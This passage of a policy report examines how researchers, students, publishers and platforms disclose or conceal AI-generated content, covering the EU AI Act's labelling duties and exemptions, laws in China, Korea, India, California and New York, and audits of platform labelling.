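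Authors mostly disclosed mild uses of AI. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned editing the text, and 2.1% mentioned using AI to generate artificial data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose each use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating data scored 4.02, the highest of 21 tasks, while editing a paper to make it more readable scored below 2.5. So the use authors disclosed most often was one their colleagues saw little need to disclose.

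This may be honest, since far more authors use AI to fix their grammar than to invent data. But admitting to help with grammar carries almost no risk, while an author who took the central hypothesis from a chatbot has a much stronger reason not to disclose it. About half of the ICLR statements also listed things the authors had not used AI for, and only 23% included a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the result.

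### The same statement 95 times

Ninety-five ICLR submissions contained the same statement, word for word, that the authors used AI to polish the language and that AI had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected shared authorship, but the papers had no authors in common. A detection program classified the statement itself as AI-generated.

Those 95 papers are less than 1% of the ICLR papers with a statement, though the count leaves out copies with a word or two changed. The statement may be true of all 95, but the reader can't tell whether the authors thought about what they had done or pasted in a paragraph that sounded safe. Steam's stock sentence about AI-assisted content has the same flaw.

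Disclosures with identical wording can still be informative. Nutrition tables look alike on every pack, but each gives specific numbers that shoppers can compare. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a similar template for papers, with blanks for what the authors used AI for, which important tasks they did without it, and how they checked the results. A dishonest author could still lie, but would have to make a specific false claim.

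Most policies require much less. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a policy on AI disclosure, and 21 of those relied on the policy of the ACM, the field's largest professional society. The ACM tells authors who are unsure to "err on the side of caution" and disclose, so over-disclosing is the safest choice for them. None of the four main societies' policies specifies which details a statement should contain, so an author can comply with a sentence that tells the reader almost nothing.

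### Why authors keep quiet

Avi Staiman, who runs a company that provides services to academic authors, writes in The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that fear is the main reason authors don't disclose AI use. A paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI can be enough to get it rejected. Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers and often asks them about this. Those conversations are not a survey, and Staiman's company has a commercial interest in the subject, but He and Bu also suggest that authors worry about harsher reviews.

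The evidence on whether the fear is justified is mixed. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes an experiment in which 402 Americans who were not researchers trusted a scientist less for delegating part of the research to AI than for delegating it to a PhD student, and expected the work to be less accurate. Editors and reviewers might react differently. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a study of research abstracts in which readers suspicious of unlabelled text became more trusting when they saw a disclosure. Readers in that study rated human-written abstracts edited by AI the clearest, and abstracts written entirely by AI the lowest for quality and trust. Authors may therefore lose nothing by disclosing AI editing, but could lose trust by disclosing more extensive use.

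Disclosing that AI translated a paper also suggests that its author is not a native English speaker, and reviewers may hold that against the work too. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose hiding such disclosures from reviewers until they have finished their reviews.

Other authors don't think the duty applies to them. According to Gray, the most widely accepted position is that copy-editing needs no disclosure. Mirończuk describes a proposal by the ethicists Resnik and Hosseini that would require disclosure only for "intentional and substantial" use and make it optional for editing, finding references and brainstorming. Both rules are sensible, since nobody needs to know about minor corrections. But authors have to decide for themselves whether AI edited a paragraph or wrote it, and nobody else sees the earlier draft. One researcher told Staiman that they report AI use only for tasks they could not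 have done alone, a personal rule much more lenient than most journals' policies.

This exception makes He and Bu's ratio of 40 to 1 hard to interpret, because their method can't distinguish a paper that AI polished from one that AI wrote. Some authors who disclosed nothing were concealing AI use that their journal required them to disclose, while others had used AI only in ways that didn't require disclosure. Nobody knows how many are in each group. Only the first group is evading the rule as this report defines evasion, so the ratio overstates evasion, perhaps by a lot.

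Some authors may not know that they used AI, because companies have built it into ordinary word processors and search engines. Others know the rules and risk not disclosing their AI use. According to Staiman, these authors have noticed that publishers rarely check, and they grow more confident each time a paper goes through. In Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model of online creators, a low chance of detection also makes concealment more attractive.

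### Authors who hide the traces

A few signs suggest that some authors who don't disclose their use of AI also try to hide it. In March and April 2024, several research teams published lists of words that had become suspiciously common in academic writing. Gray cites a study that found the best-known of those words then suddenly stopped spreading or became rarer in new papers, while less famous words associated with AI kept spreading. If authors had simply been using less AI, both groups should have declined.

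The change is more likely to have come from authors, or people working for them, who had read about the lists than from updates to the AI programs. Updates could explain part of it, but they would have had to remove the publicized words at the right moment and leave the others alone. Staiman reports a surge in requests from authors for the company to remove signs of AI from their text. Some fear failing a detection test, and others fear that an editor will notice.

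Not all of these authors are breaking a rule. Detectors sometimes flag text that people wrote entirely themselves, more often when the writer isn't a native English speaker. An author whose journal allows AI editing might still want to avoid a dispute over being flagged. Staiman says that many researchers think of AI as a kind of plagiarism, so they try to hide it when their journal only wants them to mention it. Staiman therefore advises publishers not to buy detection software, because it would reinforce the idea that AI help is forbidden.

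Estimates of AI use based on word counts miss authors who have removed the words typical of AI text, so the real gap between use and disclosure could be wider than estimated.

### Students

Universities increasingly ask students to declare AI use in coursework, with similar results. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, reviewed 55 policy documents, mostly from universities and nearly half of them British. Among documents with a single main approach, the largest group (17) relied on disclosure. Ansari found limited evidence on whether students comply, but it suggests that many do not complete required declarations.

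Universities have few ways to check whether a student's declaration of AI use is honest. Of the 23 documents that took a position on AI detectors, 16 rejected their use and one required it. Ansari concludes that courses should be redesigned around assessments that still show what a student can do, including some under controlled conditions. An oral exam, for example, tests the student's understanding whether or not the declaration was honest.

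## What do the AI-labelling laws require, and what do they exempt?

Authors and students who hide their use of AI mostly risk trouble with a journal or a university, but in the European Union some producers of AI-made content now also risk a fine. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers, which supply AI systems, to make the output detectable by software. It requires deployers, which use the systems professionally, to tell people about some of that output. Each duty has its own exceptions, so a publisher may not have to label a text for readers even when its software provider has to watermark it.

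The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) give the fullest account of both duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The provider's invisible mark

A provider whose system generates images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a format that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. The Act prescribes no technique, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, is more specific. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November.

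The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) compares the Act, the guidelines and the Code. Under the Code, images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs need two marks: signed metadata that records where the file came from, and a watermark that people can't perceive. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata and needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) needs no mark, because nobody can yet watermark it reliably. Many AI-written product reviews and social media posts will therefore be unmarked.

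Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, under an amendment that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The delay applied only to marking, so from August a chatbot launched in 2024 still had to tell people they were talking to an AI, and deployers had to start labelling.

The marks matter to producers because they raise the chance of detection, which was close to zero for the research papers and Instagram posts discussed in the last section. Deployers still need a visible label, because they must inform people who don't have software to read the marks.

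### The deployer's visible label

Deployers must label deepfakes and certain published text. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented politician counts, but one of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

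This definition covers ordinary advertising. The bakery from the first section would need a label in Europe if its advertisement showed an AI-generated muffin that looked better than the muffins it sells. It wouldn't need one for a photograph of a real muffin in front of an AI-generated kitchen, as long as the advertisement didn't mislead people about the muffin. If the bakery had software repaint most of a real photograph, it would avoid the label only if the software didn't change the muffin.

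The Code offers a free icon made of the letters "AI", with versions that add "generated" or "modified". In the Commission's user tests, icons with one of these words did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. People must be able to see the label without clicking. On a video, the label appears at the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals.

The labelling duty for text covers text that a deployer generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label goes at or near the top, and a publisher may label just the part that AI wrote.

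Some of those who spread AI content do not have to label it. Platforms that only host it are not deployers. Neither is a company that hires an advertising agency and leaves the decisions about AI to the agency, though the agency then has to label the content. Private individuals are also exempt, even if they post a deepfake on social media, unless they regularly earn money from what they do. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dell'AI Act* (2026), included a sentence denying this exemption to anyone who published AI text on public matters. The July version leaves that sentence out.

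Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A group with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €60 million, and a website with a turnover of €400,000 risks up to €12,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

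Whether material made before 2 August needs a label depends on its form. A deepfake made before that date needs none, but a text written by AI in July and published in September does. Under that wording, an advertiser with a large stock of AI pictures from before August could keep using them without labels.

### Editing, art and private matters

Providers don't have to mark output where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, an exception that also covers the deployer's labels. They also don't have to mark the output of systems that assist with standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, or of systems that don't substantially alter what the user put in. According to the European Commission's examples for these two editing exceptions, providers don't have to mark grammar corrections,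 translations, noise removal or the colouring of a black-and-white photograph, but they must mark summaries, rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, face swaps and images that combine several pictures. If a program can do both kinds of work, only the larger changes must be marked.

The definition of a deepfake itself excludes some edited images. Removing a passer-by or correcting the colours will usually not make a photograph falsely appear authentic, but heavy changes to the background of a news photograph might.

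The line between exempt editing and alteration depends on meaning, style and intent, and even a law firm can struggle to draw it. Orrick's table lists black-and-white conversion both as exempt standard editing and as an alteration that is not exempt. It also lists translations as needing a mark, although the Commission lists them as exempt. A small developer without a law firm will probably do no better. The exceptions give writers a reason to change how they work, by writing a rough draft themselves and having AI tidy it, but also a reason to describe a rewrite as a tidy-up.

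The maker of a deepfake in an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose it, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Code allows the icon in the credits, on an exhibition leaflet, on the packaging or on an entrance ticket. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. The ordinary label applies if a work both informs and entertains, or if a synthetic influencer simply demonstrates a sponsored product. An advertiser could turn the demonstration into an obvious comedy sketch, but would gain only a less prominent label.

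A label on a ticket satisfies the rule but may tell the audience very little, which makes this route closer to strategic ambiguity than to an exemption. The Commission said in its May draft that disclosure in the end credits doesn't comply, because people must know by the time they first see the content. The July guidelines omit this example, and the Code lists end credits as a possible place for disclosure while still requiring disclosure by first exposure, even though viewers reach the credits only after watching the film. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that nobody has yet given detailed guidance on what the lighter duty should look like.

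Text that doesn't concern a matter of public interest needs no visible label. The rule doesn't cover fantasy novels, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that only the person who asked for it can see. Nor does it cover advertisements and product descriptions, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. A seller of magnesium tablets could use an AI-written line saying that they come in a handy tin without labelling it, but would need to label one saying that they improve sleep. The seller could easily avoid the label by deleting the health claim, and buyers would probably lose nothing.

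This exemption is narrower than it sounds, because public interest includes politics, health, the environment and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate. In May the Commission excluded text with an entirely different purpose, such as entertainment. In July it replaced that with a narrower exclusion for short texts that communicate no real knowledge, opinion or fact. Publishers of horoscopes and celebrity news can no longer be sure whether their text is excluded.

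### Review by a human

The remaining exception is the most valuable to publishers, because it removes the label from text that clearly informs the public. Article 50 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*) lifts the duty if either a human has reviewed the AI text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if "a natural or legal person" also takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. A legal person can be a company, so no individual has to put their name to the article.

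The European Commission set out what counts in July:

- The reviewer must deliberately examine the substance of the text and have relevant knowledge of the subject. Fact-checking is the minimum.
- Editorial control means that an editor, or a similar authority, really can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.
- A spelling check, an automated review, an editorial policy that exists only on paper or a quick approval is not enough.
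- If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies.
- Whoever holds editorial responsibility must bear the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing, and their identity and contact details must be easy to find. The contact can be a function, such as an editorial desk.

The May draft did not include the fact-checking minimum or the rule about later AI changes, so someone who relied on it might have planned a review process that no longer qualifies.

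### One health article, three workflows

A lifestyle website might ask a language model for 900 words comparing diets for women over 50 with type 2 diabetes. Such an article would be very similar to one of the Commission's examples of text that needs a label, a lifestyle article on how various diets affect a disease in middle-aged women. The draft could read well but cite a clinical trial that never took place. It could also fail to warn readers who take insulin that cutting carbohydrates without adjusting the dose can make their blood sugar dangerously low.

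In the first workflow, the site publishes the draft unchanged. It must put a label at the top, and doing so clearly counts as disclosure. Readers then know that AI wrote the article, but it still contains both faults.

In the second workflow, the owner skims the draft for two minutes, corrects a typing error and clicks "approve". The site has an editorial policy and lists an editor's email address. None of this qualifies the site for the exemption, because nobody with relevant knowledge examined the substance or checked a fact. Having a second AI system check the facts wouldn't help. The site must still label the text, and if it doesn't, it is concealing its use of AI, even though its paperwork looks compliant.

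In the third workflow, a dietitian checks each claim, cannot find the trial and deletes the sentence. She adds the warning about insulin, and she could have rejected the whole piece. The company that owns the site accepts legal responsibility and publishes a contact address. The article needs no label. If an assistant then uses AI to rewrite it in a friendlier tone, the exception no longer applies. An AI-written summary for the newsletter would need its own review.

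The third workflow is reformulation, but unlike taking sugar out of a muffin, it doesn't remove what readers may dislike. The article is safer, but AI still wrote it and readers won't be told. For text, the European label has in effect come to mean that nobody has properly checked the article, which is useful to know but isn't what the words "AI generated" convey.

If the site omits the label, the second and third workflows look the same to readers, who see an article and a contact address in both cases.

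### What a publisher will choose

The cost comparison from the theory section suggests when each workflow pays. As an invented example, suppose a dietitian's review costs €90 per article and a two-minute skim costs €1. An article earns €200 on the small website and €2,000 on a large health portal. A label reduces earnings by 8%, about as much as disclosure reduced likes on TikTok. If a regulator catches an unlabelled article that nobody properly reviewed, the small site pays €5,000 and the portal €50,000.

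| Publisher | Label | Substantive review | Skim, 1 in 1,000 caught | Skim, 1 in 250 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small website | €16 | €90 | €1 + €5 = €6 | €1 + €20 = €21 |
| Health portal | €160 | €90 | €1 + €50 = €51 | €1 + €200 = €201 |

When regulators catch one case in 1,000, both publishers skim and omit the label. When they catch one in 250, the small site starts to label and the portal starts to pay for reviews. So better enforcement can produce both honest labels and real changes in production, with the reviews going to the articles that earn the most. This prediction assumes that a skim does not legally qualify for the exemption. If it did, both publishers would skim at any level of enforcement.

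Regulators may find it hard to tell whether a publisher reviewed a text or only skimmed it. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the Code, would have required publishers who used the exception to record the date of each review and a reference to the version they approved. Under the final Code, signatories don't have to document individual reviews, but they need a policy that identifies who is responsible and describes the staff and procedures. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Regulators will focus their supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

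The Commission therefore tightened the test for what counts as a review, while the Code's drafters reduced the evidence required to show that one took place. An inspector could still detect some missing reviews. A site that publishes 300 AI-drafted health articles a day would need 450 hours of review a day at the dietitian's pace, so if its policy lists one part-time editor, that editor could not have reviewed them all. An invented clinical trial is also fairly good evidence that nobody checked the facts. But a site that publishes three articles a day with no obvious errors could skim them instead of reviewing them properly and leave no sign of it.

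### Other countries put the duty elsewhere

Other governments have chosen different people to carry the duty, which changes how a producer can escape it.

| Law | Who carries the duty | What it covers | Main ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures, September 2025 | AI services, platforms and users who post | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | A user can ask for output without a visible label |
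| South Korea's AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Companies that offer AI products or services | Generative AI output, with clear notice for realistic fakes | Merely using a tool creates no duty; lighter notice for art |
| India's amended IT rules, February 2026 | Platforms and AI tools; users of large platforms must declare | Realistic audio and visual material | Good-faith editing, ordinary documents, text |
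| California's AI Transparency Act, August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks in images, audio and video | Small providers, text; the visible label is the user's choice |
| New York's synthetic-performer law, June 2026 | Whoever produces or creates an advertisement | Advertisements with AI-made human performers | Audio advertisements, many film and game advertisements, not knowing |

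China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Article 9 lets a provider omit the visible label if the user asks for this, the user agreement makes clear that the user is now responsible for labelling, and the provider keeps a record of who received the content for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file. A user who then posts the content must declare that it is AI-made, and platforms must check the metadata and add a notice themselves. Article 9 therefore passes the duty to label visibly to the user, whereas the European exception for reviewed text removes that duty altogether. The Chinese measures have no equivalent exception, so a Chinese publisher can't avoid the label by having an editor review the text.

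In South Korea the duty falls on companies that offer AI services, so a film studio or advertiser that only uses somebody else's tool doesn't have to label the result. That looks like a large gap for anyone worried about deceptive advertisements, but it also means that few producers have a reason to change their work or hide it. California's law has nearly the same effect. It requires large providers to embed a hidden mark and offer users a visible one, which a creator who fears the stigma can decline.

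India's October 2025 draft rules would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture or the first 10% of an audio clip, but the final rules require only that it be prominent. The final rules also require the largest social media platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic and to check the answer with technical tools. Asking this kind of direct question raised disclosure rates at computer science conferences.

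New York's law is the narrowest of the five and the closest to an ordinary product label. An advertiser must disclose a "synthetic performer", a digital figure that gives the impression of a human performance but isn't recognisable as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Hiring a human model removes the duty, as would using a cartoon instead. The duty applies only to someone with actual knowledge that the performer is synthetic, which gives a brand a reason not to question its agency closely, much as companies had reason not to investigate closely where their tin came from.

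### Should there be exemptions at all?

The main argument for exemptions is that a label on everything is uninformative. Suppose that, of 100 news articles, people wrote 80 using AI only to correct the grammar, AI wrote 10 that an editor then checked, and AI wrote 10 that nobody checked. A rule without exemptions would require labels on all 100, so the label would not help readers distinguish between them. The European rule requires labels on only the 10 unchecked articles. California's cancer warnings illustrate the problem with labelling too much, because they appear on so many products that they do little to help consumers choose between them.

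Freedom of expression is a separate argument for exemptions, and it applies even where labels would be informative. A prominent notice can ruin the joke in a satirical video, and a government that can force a label onto a political text can discredit that text. The Commission justifies the lighter duty for art by the potential effect on freedom of expression and of the arts. The Code also protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, which is one reason to be wary of detailed records of who reviewed what. Altay and Gilardi found that labels reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones, so labelling an article that a competent editor has checked would make readers doubt something they have good reason to believe.

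An exemption can also improve the product. If the site had to label the diabetes article no matter what it did, it would have less reason to pay the dietitian.

Critics can respond by citing the Code, which states that the label is meant to inform people about content's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. On that view an editor's review is irrelevant, because checking an article doesn't change who wrote it. In the example, AI wrote 20 of the 100 articles, and the European rule requires labels on only ten. A reader who objects to AI writing because of its effect on journalists' jobs has no way to avoid the other ten. The missing label may even mislead readers, who could reasonably assume that a person wrote the text. American shoppers faced the same problem with refined sugar from genetically modified beets.

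The Act also treats editorial review inconsistently. An editor's review exempts an AI-written article from labelling but not an AI-generated photograph beside it, however carefully the editor checked that the picture matches the facts. The difference makes sense if people trust photographs, but not prose, as records of events, though it makes less sense if the purpose is to tell people where content came from.

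The exemption also costs some publishers much more than others. A newspaper with a health desk already does the review, so it gets the exemption almost free. An independent blogger must find an expert or print the label, though the blogger's article may be no worse. Garina notes that several key concepts depend on case-by-case judgement, including the boundary between deepfakes and ordinary editing and the scope of artistic work. These vague boundaries favour producers who can afford advice or are willing to risk being wrong.

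Whether the exemption for reviewed text is justified depends mostly on what readers want to know. A genuine review is more useful than a label if they want to know whether to rely on a text, but it can't replace the label if they want to know who wrote it. A publisher could provide both kinds of information by printing "written with AI, checked by a dietitian". The Act allows this but gives publishers no incentive to do it.

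The weakness in the evidence would be easier to fix than the disagreement about purpose. If the Code restored the date and version reference from its first draft, an editor could fill them in within a few seconds per article. The owner who skims for two minutes could fill them in too, so they wouldn't prove that a review was careful. But they would give a regulator a dated claim to compare with the number of articles the same editor approved that day.

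## Since the AI rules took effect, have producers disclosed, changed or looked for a way out?

Labels on AI-generated content seem to be more common than before the rules, but platforms' software adds many of them without the producer's help. Most of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that researchers found on four large platforms in August 2026 had no label. No one has published a count of the European publishers who rely on the exemption for reviewed text, or of how many of them actually review it.

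Producers can end up in any of five groups. The table gives a European example of each and what researchers or governments have counted.

| Group | Example | What anyone has counted |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | An advertiser puts the "AI" icon on a deepfake | Labels on samples of posts from four platforms, and some official totals from China |
| Outside the rule | A private individual posts a deepfake for fun | Nothing separately |
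| Exempt after a real change | A dietitian checks and corrects an AI-written health article | Nothing |
| Exempt on paper only | The site's owner skims the article and clicks "approve" | Nothing |
| Covered but silent | An advertiser posts a deepfake without a label | Unlabelled deepfakes, mixed with posts outside the rule |

A European publisher that is exempt only on paper also legally conceals its use of AI, but unlike one that simply does not disclose it, it has paperwork to show an inspector.

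### Who signed Europe's code

Signing the voluntary Code of Practice is the easiest European response to observe. Of the 266 signatories on the European Commission's list of 18 November, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. On 9 September, Locize (2026), a company that sells translation software, had counted 83 signatories to the providers' section and 152 to the deployers' section. In ten weeks, the number of signatories rose by 24% for providers and 44% for deployers.

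The providers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta. A year earlier, Meta declined to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta may have more to gain from this one, since Instagram looks for other companies' marks to decide which posts to label. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, signed the 2025 code but isn't on the new list. ByteDance, Amazon, Adobe, Midjourney and ElevenLabs aren't on it either.

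Companies that haven't signed the code aren't necessarily refusing to comply. They can still join, and the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that those that don't must show their compliance some other way. They may also get more requests for information from regulators.

The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the advertising agency McCann's offices in seven south-east European capitals. Several Greek and Lithuanian news sites signed, but the best-known newspapers of France, Germany and Spain did not. A newspaper whose editors already check everything has little reason to make commitments about labels it doesn't expect to use. A signature is only a promise and doesn't show that the company has labelled anything.

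### Advice about the exemptions

Suppliers and law firms have been explaining the exemptions to their clients. Locize tells customers on its website that "For translated content nothing moves", which is right about the provider's invisible mark. The law firm Philip Lee (2026) describes the human-review exemption in one sentence that closely follows the Act's wording. The firm wrote before the Commission published its July guidelines, so a client who read only that sentence would not know that the review must at least include fact-checking.

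Neither statement is wrong, and a producer looking for a way out can easily read both, but they don't show how many producers have taken one.

Counting them may be easier now that the grace period for older AI systems has ended. Since 2 December, a researcher could in principle run watermark detectors on a thousand unlabelled health articles and ask the publishers of the watermarked ones who reviewed them. The sample would overrepresent careless publishers, because an editor who thoroughly rewrote an article might also have removed its watermark.

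### An audit of four platforms

The best count so far covers pictures and video. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five connected with AI. They collected 10,722 posts, and three of the researchers checked a random 500 against the Commission's definition of a deepfake.

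The risk-related words had produced 400 of those 500 posts, and 43 of the 400 were deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried an AI label. With so few posts, the true labeling rate for this kind of material could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. Only one of the 43 mentioned AI in its caption. Among deepfakes in the sample with a known view count, the median had 160,000 views.

The 29 unlabelled deepfakes cannot all be assumed to violate the AI Act. The sample includes posts from as far back as August 2023, and a deepfake made before 2 August 2026 needs no label. Private individuals are exempt regardless of when they post, and the researchers did not sort the posts by who made them. They state that they did not set out to assess legal compliance.

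Many of the 29 probably did break a platform's own rules. In August 2026 TikTok and YouTube required creators to label realistic AI content, and Instagram required it for video, the only format the researchers collected there. X let creators add a label but did not require one.

The audit may also have missed the best fakes, because the researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs of it. If the people who make those fakes take more trouble to remove the marks, the true share with a label is below 33%.

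Counting posts with tags such as "madewithai" will make disclosure look more common than it is, because creators who use those tags have already decided to tell people. On Instagram, 74% of the posts found by searching for such words had an AI label, compared with 19% of those found with the risk-related words. Many posts in the second group were real footage with nothing to label, so the two figures don't measure honesty.

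Creators had applied 42% of the labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok, and the platforms' software had added the rest. A label on TikTok is therefore weak evidence that the creator chose to be honest. X and YouTube don't reveal enough to tell who applied their labels. A year earlier, the non-profit AI Forensics found that on TikTok accounts that use AI agents to post, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok had labelled 1%. The two samples are too different to measure a trend, though Rijsbosch and colleagues also conclude that platforms now apply a larger share of the labels.

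### What automatic labels do to a creator's choice

In September the same researchers tested whether platforms label AI content when its creator doesn't disclose it. They used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them from an empty account with the standard settings. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

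Instagram seems to have improved a lot. In an earlier test in 2026, the publication Indicator uploaded material made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. Instagram labelled only 14% of it, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third.

But creators know which tool made their file, so their chance of detection can be well above or below 61%. The platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Google's Gemini, but only two of seven made with Luma and one of seven made with Kling, a Chinese generator. These figures are rough, with one picture and one video per tool, but the gap is wide. Someone who wants to avoid the label could switch generators, much as food companies switched from beet sugar to cane, and the picture would still be AI-made.

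The missing labels were only partly the toolmakers' fault. Fifteen of the 17 files, including those from Kling, carried a mark the researchers could read with free software. Instagram and X labeled the files from OpenAI, but TikTok and YouTube did not. Adobe and xAI, which aren't on the Commission's list of signatories, both put signed metadata in their files, so whether a company had signed the Code was not a good guide to whether it marked its files. The compliance deadline for most of these tools was also not until December.

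Even good detection gives creators little reason to disclose AI use when the only consequence of being caught is that the platform adds the missing label, as in the test. Suppose a label costs a creator $100 in lost views. At a 61% detection rate, not disclosing costs $61 on average, compared with $100 for disclosing. Not disclosing is cheaper unless being caught costs at least $164, since 0.61 × 164 is about 100.

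Some experiments suggest that viewers trust a creator less when someone else reveals the AI use than when the creator discloses it. That loss of trust could be an extra penalty for not disclosing, but only if viewers know who applied the label. TikTok and Instagram show this, and YouTube doesn't.

The mark is also easy to lose. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still find. Only TikTok consistently attached a new mark for the label it had added. A video saved from one platform and posted on another may therefore carry less evidence of its origin than the generator gave it, even if nobody tried to hide it.

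Some correct labels also give viewers very little information. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were visible on the post itself, and the rest appeared in the description, a click or two away. Other producers choose to disclose this vaguely, but here the platform decides where the label appears.

### China's first year

China has published far more enforcement figures than anyone else, but they are hard to interpret. In February 2026, regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). Those totals also include invented incidents and impersonations of public figures. Yicai Global (2026) reports that regulators removed 520,000 short videos and penalised 68,000 accounts from January to May, but these figures cover misleading videos of all kinds and probably overlap with the February campaign.

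The largest totals are not counts of missing labels. The 5.61 million items in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) include violent and vulgar material and content that harms children. An earlier phase of the same campaign removed another 6 million items and took action against 14,000 AI products, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

The most informative figures cover six platforms over about a month to March 2026. MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026) reports that the platforms added labels to more than 600,000 videos, removed more than 37,000 and suspended more than 3,400 accounts. Some of these labels were for staged scenes, not AI. Still, the platforms labelled about 16 videos for every one they removed, so when producers did not disclose, the platform usually added the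 label itself.

None of these totals comes with a denominator. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. At that rate, 600,000 labels in a month is about one for every 6,500 uploads, but nobody knows how many of those uploads were made with AI. Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June, though this is one person's observation and gives no rate.

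### Selling the unlabelled version

Chinese rules let users ask for AI output without a visible label. According to Qian, ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina reserves this option for paying subscribers and puts a watermark on free users' output. Another ByteDance service, Dramart, also offers output without a watermark but explains the rules to the user when it does.

A subscriber who posts the clean version without declaring the AI is covered by the rules but has not disclosed, so the provider's exemption makes it easier for subscribers to conceal their use of AI. Some subscribers have good reasons to pay, such as an illustrator who is happy to disclose the AI in a caption but doesn't want a logo across the picture. According to Qian, how much providers profit from the exemption is speculative.

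People who don't want to pay have other options. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove watermarks, and free programs do the same. Some AI companies have tools that remove the watermarks their own generators add. The hidden label in the file's metadata is supposed to remain after the watermark is removed, but a screenshot doesn't keep it.

Companies have faced mild consequences so far. In April 2026 the regulator summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina, for failing to label AI content effectively, as Jiang reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). The measures were inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible, according to China Daily (2026). Dreamina's paid tier alone would not have broken the rule if Dreamina met the conditions of the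 exemption.

### Human work with an AI label

Automatic detection also labels work by people who didn't use AI. Qian reports that Rednote and Weibo users complain of warnings on text they wrote themselves in a popular format. Digital artists find "may contain AI" on their drawings so often that some now livestream themselves at work to prove otherwise. There is no count of these errors. Proving that a drawing is human-made takes as long as drawing it, a burden that regulators presumably didn't intend.

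Partly edited pictures are the hardest to detect. Qian cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI and 55% on real photographs that AI had partly changed. Rednote says it has human reviewers to catch what the software misses, but they can check only a small share of the more than 9 million posts a day.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* collected 40 platforms' rules between April and June 2025 and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal against an AI label. TikTok users couldn't remove a label that the platform had applied. The model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, however, assumes that free appeals against wrong labels are available.

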